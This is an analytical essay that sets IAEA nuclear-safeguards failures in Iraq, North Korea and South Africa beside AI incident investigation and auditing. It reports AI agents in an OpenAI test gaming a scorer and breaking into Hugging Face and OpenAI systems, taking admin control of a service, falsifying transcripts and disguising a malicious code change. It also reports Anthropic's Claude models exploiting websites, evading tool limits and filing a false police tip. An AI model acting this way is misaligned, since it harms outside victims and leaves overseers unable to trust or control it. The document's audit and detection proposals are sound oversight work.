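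Some useful information did exist. American forces bombed the plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the air campaign because the United States suspected it of nuclear work, but the IAEA had not known that the plant produced uranium. According to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), Iraq's search for centrifuge parts had left many traces in open sources by the late 1980s. Trevor Findlay, who studies the IAEA at the University of Melbourne, writes in the university's magazine, *Pursuit* (2022), that the press had reported nuclear smuggling and that Saddam Hussein had spoken publicly of his nuclear ambitions. But at the time, inspectors could not consider media reports when they assessed compliance.

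Better sharing would still have left large gaps. On the eve of the bombing, the American target list included two nuclear sites, while inspectors later found twenty or more. Iraq had developed electromagnetic separation almost entirely at home, and Baute believes that hardly anyone outside the core group knew about it. The centrifuge work was easier to detect because Iraq had to buy so much abroad.

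Inspectors had little incentive to be suspicious. Governments in effect nominated them, and nobody selected them for investigative skill. In the early years they received little training, and headquarters filed their reports carelessly. Some staff suspected that if they found a violation, member states or the agency's own leaders would press them to ignore it or delay reporting it. Chen Zak, writing for the Washington Institute, urged the agency to give up its "don't rock the boat" culture and praise inspectors for reporting problems, even embarrassing ones.

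The report's conclusion about material under safeguards could be accurate and still mislead, because a busy reader might overlook that limit and assume the whole country was complying. The agency was more explicit after the war, warning in a 1998 report, quoted by FAS, that finding "no indication" of prohibited activities in Iraq did not establish their "non-existence".

### Mandate, member states or culture

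People who know the agency well disagree about which of these failings came first. Baute blames the mandate. He writes that governments in the 1980s trusted states to keep their treaty promises, so they saw the IAEA's task as checking what those states declared. He calls this a mistake of "the whole community" and rejects the idea that the agency itself had failed. Baute led the agency's work in Iraq for years and has some reason to spread the blame, but he is right that the routine system had no way to look for an undeclared plant.

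A narrow mandate can explain why an inspector at Tuwaitha stayed in the permitted buildings, but not why nobody at IAEA headquarters in Vienna asked to see the others. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all of its nuclear material, declared or not. During the negotiations on the model agreement, South Africa had proposed limiting safeguards to what states declared, and the other governments rejected the idea because a state could cheat by leaving material out of its declaration. Special inspections gave the agency at least one way to look for undeclared material.

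The preferences of member states explain this better. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the safeguards department, recalled that the 1970 negotiations created something close to a taboo, and that "looking for clandestine activities was out of the question". So the governments that insisted on the word "all" also made clear that they did not want inspectors to search. The agency depends on those governments for its budget and access, and it had reason to expect trouble if it used its powers. When it asked North Korea for a special inspection in 1993, North Korea refused.

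John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, described other pressures in a review of Findlay's 2022 book on the subject for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The agency's workload was growing rapidly, and it had few techniques for finding undeclared material. It also feared that states would reject a "police-like" operation, and it hoped that national intelligence services would find and report any secret programme. But the agency could not compel the services to share what they knew, and they were reluctant to do so for fear of exposing their sources.

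This explanation also has a weak point, which is that the agency gave way to an objection over Iraq that it had not tested. Even after Israel bombed Iraq's largest reactor on suspicion that it was part of a weapons programme, the agency kept visiting the same four locations.

Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, attributes the missed violation partly to assumptions that IAEA staff no longer noticed. On this view, every organisation relies partly on such assumptions, and the IAEA's included the belief that no state would deliberately cheat by running a secret fuel cycle alongside its declared one. The agency had at first set undeclared activities aside because building a worldwide system for declared material was hard enough. Inspectors with engineering backgrounds were also more comfortable with things they could measure. As memories of the negotiations faded, new staff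 took this limited task to be the whole job. No major violation came to light before Iraq, so their experience seemed to confirm this.

Findlay thinks the word "diversion" may be part of why the violation was missed. It suggests moving something away from its proper use, which suited the early agreements on American exports. A state that secretly mines uranium and builds a plant to enrich it has not diverted anything in that sense.

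The best evidence for Findlay's argument is that the agency's own lawyers misunderstood its unused power to conduct special inspections. Laura Rockwood, later a senior legal adviser at the agency, joined in 1985 and was surprised to find that even the lawyers assumed safeguards covered only declared material. They also assumed that the agency could not use special inspections to look into suspected undeclared activities. Fear of member states might have led them to advise against a special inspection, but it would not by itself have led them to believe that the agency lacked the power to conduct one.

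Bytchkov and Carlson put more weight on the written procedures. They argue that before 1991 an inspector's culture consisted largely of knowing the Safeguards Criteria, the agency's detailed instructions for checking facilities. These followed from a concept developed in the 1960s for individual plants, so the system had trained inspectors to think only about declared plants. They also object to treating culture as the property of a single organisation, since governments and industry helped to form it. Findlay largely accepts this point and counts both among the contributors to safeguards culture.

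A more serious problem is that culture is hard to test as a cause. Much of Findlay's evidence is recollections from people who already knew the outcome. In 1993 Hooper tried hard to find out why the agency had concentrated on declared material, and spent a couple of weeks on the question with David Fischer, one of the agency's most experienced veterans. He concluded that there was no answer. Findlay considers this typical of how assumptions take hold in an organisation. A sceptic could reply that "culture" is then only a name for whatever the other explanations don't account for.

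The three explanations probably describe successive stages of the same failure. Governments discouraged searches in 1970, and the agency wrote procedures that left them out. By 1985 the agency's own lawyers thought it had no power to search, and it had stopped asking to, so member states no longer needed to object.

Using the power to request a special inspection might not have been enough. Baute thinks the agency could have established with its existing rights that something was going on in Iraq, but would have needed new rights to discover the rest. Even under the ceasefire, Iraq stripped buildings and moved magnets by the truckload, and it would have found this easier with notice of a special inspection. Still, every part of the weapons programme had begun at Tuwaitha, so the rest of that site would have been the right place to ask to see. If Iraq had refused, the Board of Governors could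 at least have considered the refusal several years before the war.

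## Finding out why a violation was missed: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July. The conduct developed inside a test that OpenAI was running, much as Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha developed close to where people were already looking.

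### A research model under test

Two models took part. According to OpenAI, the main one was a research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and that was about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol. A small number of staff used this model, and OpenAI never meant to release it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that it made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards it builds into its products because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability.

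In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Its designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and in the process found one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and some 700 joined the attack. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them.

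OpenAI had built the test to measure an ability. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had reached their answers, but it did not, so an agent could have earned full marks despite cheating or other serious misconduct.

### The warnings

OpenAI's technical report includes several signs that people noticed before it understood what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
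|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a message board in late June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
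| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated, linked the two cases on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise that its own models were responsible. The delay would be nearly eight weeks if counted from the sighting in May, though that may be too harsh, since OpenAI found no evidence connecting the agents' activity on Hugging Face that month with the attack in July. But the research model was in training while agents were using the earlier message board, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

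The alert on 19 July was also partly luck. Agents triggered it by breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, a step that contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. Without that break-in, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

Even the clean-up showed how hard it is to keep track of models. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of research models. Six days later it found another checkpoint from the family still running.

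### The terms of the outside investigation

Before OpenAI had answers, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted a list of thirteen points to explore, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI let in Greenblatt and two METR employees, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, to investigate.

They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

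The agreement also ruled out examining how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had listed all three among the subjects for such an investigation in a post published the day before. The investigators were also not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message board in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure.

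Within those limits, the investigators had generous access. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning, along with the contents of the message board. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

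The access also improved during the work. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search that produced 1,196, and METR tested how much was still missing.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to do the analysis.

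### What the investigators could not establish

Semafor estimated that the transcripts alone contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, which would have taken the three investigators about nine years to read at a novel a day each. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About one in twenty of the agents under investigation ran on that same public model.

METR reports that the AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart, and that one of them invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of the analyst review the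 case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the change.

The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. METR found no instance of the model lying to it, but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

An auditor could plant transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the AI analyst finds, just as nuclear inspectors test an operator's instruments against known standards. This would give the auditor an error rate to report, though planted cases are probably easier to spot than real ones. A second model from a different developer would also help, if the company gave it access to the data, but neither check would be perfect.

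The records were also open to doubt, because agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, and reasoned that agents capable of perfect tampering would have left some intermediate attempts behind. But it could not rule out that agents had altered other records. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents probably had enough control to delete messages, although METR thinks it unlikely that they did. An auditor should ask for logs that are stored from the start where the agents under test cannot reach them.

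### A good precedent, or too narrow?

OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day as METR. OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, and argued that the guardrails on its public products would have detected them. METR had not seen this account beforehand, and checking it was outside METR's scope. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but they were working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

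The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do, which affects the remedy. OpenAI writes that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer. A company that believed its problem was stolen answers would guard them more closely, which would have done little here.

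Critics said OpenAI had disclosed too little and set too narrow terms for the outside investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. A day later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, praised METR's report as far more revealing and faulted OpenAI for reflecting so little on its decisions and safety culture. Others objected that OpenAI had insisted on very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Some wanted an investigator with the powers of an air accident board.

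METR was more positive and thought the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations, because OpenAI had brought in independent researchers while its own inquiry was still running and had kept giving them more data. METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators again. It said this had influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

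METR's case is a strong precedent for access, because few companies have shown outsiders over a thousand unedited records of their models misbehaving. Its scope is a poor precedent, since all seven questions concern the agents and the test, and none covers why OpenAI took so long to notice. Anyone who wants to know that has to rely mostly on OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI missed it

The five questions that help explain the failure in Iraq also apply to this case. The first is whether the conduct lay outside what anybody was checking. Until recently, outside evaluators had often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release would never have reached that point. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that such tests could not have caught the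 incident because it arose much earlier in development.

Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that such tests do not cover the risks of internal deployment or the controls around a model, and that a model's awareness of being tested can distort the results. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is hard to rebut in the case of the research model.

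It is less complete for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who gave the released version impossible tasks with its safeguards off might well have seen it try to cheat. But testing one agent alone would not have shown what hundreds would do once they could talk to each other.

Lack of access explains why outsiders missed the conduct, but not why OpenAI did. The company could already inspect its own systems, and its responders had connected the message board with ExploitGym by 27 June. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. That would probably have let them see the alerts of late June and early July, but employees saw those alerts and the tests continued. Besides access, an embedded assessor needs a way to make someone senior respond to a warning.

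The best-supported explanation is that information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July about the message board or why it mattered, although a team had seen one in May and responders had seen one in June. More general warnings were also available. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in May in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments or hiding what they had done. OpenAI was one of four companies that contributed information to METR's study.

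There is much less evidence about habits and incentives, because METR had no mandate to look at OpenAI's decisions and OpenAI explains little of its staff's reasoning. Staff restarted the cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. Perhaps they had come to see cheating as a routine fault. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend, a constant problem, and says it has patched the vast majority of cases it has seen. People who keep fixing the same kind of fault may stop asking whether the next one is different, much as IAEA staff stopped asking about undeclared plants. Pressure to finish the tests would explain the restart equally well. An investigator could try to distinguish between these explanations by asking who approved the restart and what they had read beforehand.

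METR's report makes the limits of its investigation clear, with a long account of missing data, unreliable analysis and excluded topics. Shorter versions may leave these limits out. Someone who hears only that METR and Redwood investigated the attack could easily suppose that they had approved OpenAI's safeguards, which they never examined.

### How far the parallel with Iraq goes

In both cases the conduct lay outside the usual scope of inspection, and the organization responsible for monitoring learned of it from others. Discovery took a war, foreign intelligence and a Security Council resolution in the IAEA's case, and a public announcement by the victim and an alarm in a different part of its network in OpenAI's. Both organizations had earlier clues, but OpenAI's were far better than the press reports about Iraq's purchases because its own staff had collected them.

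The parallel fails on intent, because Iraq's government hid its programme on purpose and nothing published so far shows that OpenAI meant to hide anything. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, went public the next day and asked outsiders to look at the records. The agents did try to conceal their actions, but mainly from a scorer they had partly imagined.

An auditor therefore has to check a company's ability to notice misconduct as well as its honesty in reporting it. An inspector in Iraq could assume that someone in the government knew the truth, and that the right document or defector would reveal it. At OpenAI, nobody may have known the whole truth before 20 July. If an auditor had asked on 14 July whether OpenAI's models had attacked anyone, the company could have answered no in good faith and been wrong. One way to check that ability would be to stage a harmless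 breach inside a test environment and time how long the right person takes to hear about it.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic had a milder case of the same problem. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published on 9 October 2026, disclosed that Claude models had misbehaved on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal and said it had informed the White House and each agency involved.

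The incident that drew the most attention involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the model sent in a false tip, posing as someone who might know something about the case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

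A delay like this has two parts: the time a company takes to find the violation and the time it then takes to tell those affected. OpenAI was slow to find its agents' attack but quick to report it. An auditor should ask when the company found the violation and when it told those affected, because slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow notification is usually a management decision. Rules that set a reporting deadline only from when a company becomes aware of an incident do nothing about slow detection.

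Anthropic had already missed an incident in a search of its own. In July it used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search left out another set of transcripts that also involved internet access. These contained a fourth case, from January.

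The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four serious cases and no others. Anthropic had come across the overlooked transcripts in August, about seven months after the January incident, while preparing files for METR.

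## Testing whether a declaration is complete

Anthropic could not have found the January incident by searching the same transcripts more carefully. To discover that records are incomplete, an inspector needs a second trace of the same activity, produced in a different way, and a reason to expect the two to agree.

Suppose the wholesaler with the undeclared warehouse began the year with no stock. Its suppliers' invoices show 1,000 crates delivered, and its customers' receipts show 700 sold, so the declared warehouse should hold 300. The inspector counts 200. The inspector doesn't know where the other 100 are, but knows something is missing from the list. In 1992, IAEA inspectors reached the same position in North Korea by using chemical analysis instead of invoices.

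### What North Korea declared

North Korea (the DPRK) joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. Until then the agency had officially known of only a small research reactor and a related test assembly, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). The report added a larger reactor, two still larger ones under construction, a fuel plant and a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory" at Yongbyon. The laboratory was in fact a reprocessing plant, a facility for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

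Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, visited that month. Officials said that the plant had separated plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods. The yield was about 100 grams, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), or little more than 1 per cent of a significant quantity. The officials also mentioned a few grams from a laboratory experiment in the 1970s. Blix's team asked whether there had been a pilot plant between the experiment and the full-sized building, and the officials said there had not.

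At first, the North Koreans invited IAEA officials to visit any site, declared or not, and let inspectors sample the plutonium, the waste and the dust inside the glove boxes (sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium). Demetrius Perricos, who worked on the case, told PNNL that the North Koreans did not realise how much the agency could learn from such samples.

### What the samples showed

The first test estimated when the plutonium had been separated. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so any found later has formed since the separation. After one year, about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has become americium, and after three years about 14 per cent. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, dust from the clean end of the process should all have been the same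 age. Albright reports that the samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

In the second test, inspectors compared the declared plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so each batch of fuel has a recognisable mixture. Reprocessing leaves some plutonium in the waste, and its mixture should match that of the separated plutonium. In North Korea the two differed, and Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, as well as undeclared waste from producing the plutonium it had declared.

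The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or run at higher power, than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium in total. North Korea replied that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had ignored differences between parts of the reactor. These objections were reasonable, and some American and IAEA officials thought they might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove box measurements.

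Inspectors could not tell from this evidence how much plutonium was missing. North Korea might have processed extra fuel from the research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or fuel from the larger reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. The amount of waste would help show which it had done. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. If North Korea had separated one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, it would have had to hide about 1,600 cubic metres of waste.

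### The refused inspection

In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the reprocessing plant. It appeared to have one storey and contained military equipment. The United States then supplied satellite photographs taken during construction, which showed a lower storey that the North Koreans had since buried. According to Albright, they also showed trenches running towards the reprocessing plant, as if for pipes. Other photographs showed a second site, laid out like the waste store at Tuwaitha in Iraq, being covered with earth and planted with trees. The waste store that North Korea had declared nearby was new and barely used.

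Blix first asked for an informal visit, hoping this would be easier for North Korea to accept. After two months of letters and meetings, he formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear purpose. It also objected to the agency's use of information from another country. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore evidence about where the missing waste might be (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993).

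Later that month the Board of Governors met in closed session, looked at the satellite photographs and backed the request without a vote. It gave North Korea one month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council merely invited North Korea to comply.

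The Board found that North Korea had denied required access and that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted. It did not find that North Korea had diverted any. The laboratory results justified asking for access but could not replace it.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. The IAEA could also check North Korea's account by measuring a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the larger reactor's core. This would test the claim that almost all the original fuel had stayed there since 1986. But in 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor too quickly for inspectors to select the rods, then offered samples from the storage pond. The agency refused because nobody could tell where in the core those rods had been.

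Albright estimated that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kilograms of plutonium, but warned that such estimates could be too high because nobody making them wanted to underestimate. An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the programme and postponed inspection of the suspected waste sites for at least five years. Fischer concluded that the United States had in effect decided to accept uncertainty about the past. That uncertainty has persisted, and in September 2022 the IAEA reported that it had had no access to any site in the country since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

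### Rebuilding fifteen years of production in South Africa

South Africa also faced doubts about its past, but it wanted inspectors to resolve them. It joined the treaty in 1991 and declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1993 it disclosed that it had built nuclear weapons and taken them apart. By then it had melted the bomb material into ingots. Inspectors could weigh the ingots, but they needed another way to tell whether any were missing.

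Ordinary material accountancy was little help. An enrichment plant splits uranium into product and leftover material, called tails. In principle, the uranium-235 entering the plant should equal the amount in the product and tails together. But each kilogram of bomb-grade product can leave more than 200 kilograms of tails, so an error of 0.02 percentage points in the tails' uranium-235 content would equal about 5 per cent of the uranium-235 in the product. For a plant that had made 500 kilograms of product, that error is almost a significant quantity. South Africa had treated its tails as worthless and hauled them away, and inspectors found thousands of waste drums on a hillside.

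But the plant's operators had kept detailed records for 15 years, longer than their own rules required. Rich Hooper's team went through them with hand calculators, reconstructed how the plant had run, estimated its losses and worked out how much it could reasonably have produced. Hooper told PNNL that he gave his estimate before he learned the declared figure.

The records belonged to the party under inspection, which might have forged them. Inspectors took small samples of the paper and ink, and laboratories in several countries confirmed the dates. Hooper found the handwriting and habits of individual operators even more convincing, since he doubted that anyone could fake them over so many years. The operators had also written the records to run a plant, long before anyone asked them to justify a declaration. Staff who had worked there explained the entries that the inspectors could not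 interpret.

The result was an estimate of what the plant could have made, which left some uncertainty about what it did make. Kelley, who worked on the South African inspections, writes that the IAEA officially finished checking the correctness of the first report by 1995. Analysis of some highly enriched waste took until 2012, although Kelley regards this as an accounting problem and not a sign of a surviving weapons programme. The agency first drew its broader conclusion for South Africa in 2010. The work would now be hard to repeat because in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day inspections, and it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.

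### Swipe sampling

The glove-box samples from North Korea were an early use of environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect tiny traces of material from buildings, equipment or their surroundings. To take a swipe sample, an inspector wipes a surface, as at Tarmiya, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in any microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to no more than 5 per cent, a particle enriched to 60 per cent needs an explanation. Cleaning helps to hide such traces, but removing every particle is hard.

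Swipe sampling shows what kind of material has been present, but not how much. Particles can also travel from one place to another. Inspectors in South Africa unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a site for testing explosives. Kelley reports that they traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium. A swipe result is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it cannot prove by itself that anyone processed uranium where the inspector found it.

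The IAEA took environmental sampling from national laboratories and used it in Iraq in 1991, then in North Korea the following year. In 1993 it began a reform programme, Programme 93+2, which included testing the technique at ordinary nuclear sites. *End User Needs for Enhanced IAEA Safeguards Information Management Capabilities* (Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues, 1994) reports that the field trials were under way by July 1994 and that the team urgently needed a computer system to record each sample's origin and laboratory results. Sampling became a routine safeguards measure in 1996, and the 1997 Additional Protocol gave inspectors the right to take samples at more places.

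### Tracing a hundred messages at OpenAI

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could also compare the messages on the agents' improvised board with the agents' transcripts. If they could not find the transcript of the agent that wrote a message, OpenAI had not given them all the relevant transcripts.

They first tried this in early August, when they had about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and judged that 15 concerned the attack. They could identify who had written only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. OpenAI had decided a few days earlier not to assemble a much broader set because that would take too long, but it now invited the investigators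 back to analyse a more complete one.

Once they had about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators drew another 100 messages, and an AI analyst searched for the point at which an agent had written each one. METR reports that the analyst found the exact action for 93 of them. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, in several cases because the transcript ended early or because a reset of the agent's container (its isolated workspace) had erased part of the record. It found neither for the remaining message.

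The size of the sample limits what this can show. Let p be the true share of messages whose authors are missing from the transcripts. The chance of drawing no more than one such message in 100 is

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99

This falls to 2.5 per cent when p is about 5.4 per cent, which is the upper end of a standard 95 per cent confidence interval. Between 94.6 and almost 100 per cent of messages therefore came from authors covered by the transcripts. METR's conclusion that the figure was "well over 95%" is a reasonable best guess, but slightly stronger than the sample supports on its own. Of 100 messages, 93 were traced to an exact action, which gives an interval of about 86 to 97 per cent. METR estimated that it had covered a bit over 90 per cent of activity on the board, and a separate estimate of the records lost in resets was consistent with this.

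Agents wrote about 63,000 messages, so even 5 per cent is a lot. Some 3,400 messages could still have come from agents whose transcripts were missing. The test also counts messages instead of agents, so an agent that read the board and joined the attack but never posted could be missing without affecting the result. Agents also communicated in other places, although OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95 per cent of the messages sent through the same software service. Some matches may also be wrong, because an AI analyst did the matching.

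The test was still well worth running. It exposed a serious gap in the first set with only 100 messages, and it gave both sides a number to discuss instead of a suspicion that something was missing.

### Checking computing time and internal use

Two similar checks seem worth trying, one on computing time and one on the models that staff use. METR's investigation included neither, and the figures below are worked examples.

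To check for undeclared work, an auditor would take the log of jobs run on a developer's chips, draw hours of chip time at random, and try to match each one to a declared training run or other declared activity. If undeclared work took up 5 per cent of the time, 59 draws would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. If it took up 1 per cent, the auditor would need 299 draws for the same chance. Large jobs are the easiest to catch because they take up more chip time.

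A dishonest company could attach the name of a declared run to a hidden one, so the auditor should also check whether each run is a plausible size. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (weight) for every token (word fragment) it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. On chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that takes about 4.2 million chip-hours. If the log lists 6 million for this run, the company should be able to explain the other 1.8 million.

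A discrepancy may well have an innocent explanation, since runs crash, researchers repeat experiments, and the rule does not fit every kind of model or training. Innocent discrepancies would probably be large enough to hide the adaptation of an existing model, so the check would be most useful for finding a whole undeclared training run.

The second check would compare the developer's list of models with its records of internal use. Whenever an employee or an automated tool sends a request to a model, the company's systems can record which checkpoint answered. An auditor could extract every distinct checkpoint from those records and look for any the developer had not declared. Random sampling would work badly because, if an undeclared checkpoint answered one request in 100,000, the auditor would need to sample about 300,000 requests for a good chance of seeing it.

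Labels can also be wrong, so the auditor would want a digital fingerprint of the weights loaded onto the chips. The fingerprint changes if even one number in the weights file changes. This check could also help an honest company that has lost track of a checkpoint, as OpenAI did after the attack.

### Who controls the second trace

The nuclear cross-check was so powerful because the inspected party did not control both of the traces being compared. North Korea could bury its waste, but it could not change how fast plutonium-241 decays, so to deceive inspectors it would have had to anticipate every measurement and prepare samples that agreed with one another. Most AI cross-checks fail this condition because a developer can usually edit both its training records and its usage logs to make them agree.

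Message tracing had the same weakness, because OpenAI supplied both the message board and the transcripts. The test could show that OpenAI had selected too few transcripts, but it would have missed an agent whose messages and transcript had both been removed. METR had one small outside check. Hugging Face reported cutting off access to its systems on 13 July, and the transcripts showed the agents losing access at that time.

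Cross-checking a company's own records still helps catch carelessness, which was probably the problem with the first set of transcripts. To guard against deceit, an auditor should look for records held by someone else. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has bills and usage data. If the developer owns them, the auditor can check electricity meter readings, but these are weaker evidence because they don't show which model the chips were training. A victim's logs can be excellent evidence, but they exist only after an attack.

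An auditor could also make it harder for a company to rewrite its own logs. Every day the company would send an outsider a digital fingerprint of that day's logs, which reveals nothing about their contents. If an auditor later asked for the logs, checking them against the fingerprints would expose any changes made since. Like South Africa's plant records, the entries would have been settled before the company knew what an auditor would ask, although the company could still have written false entries from the start.

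## Gaining access beyond declared sites and finished models

Inspectors who find a gap in the records may not have the right to look elsewhere for an explanation. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, they generally had to request a special inspection to go anywhere other than agreed points inside declared facilities, and North Korea refused such a request. The Additional Protocol gave inspectors a more routine way to get access. AI auditors now face a similar problem when a developer offers only its finished model, because the developer has then decided what they can inspect.

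### What the Additional Protocol added

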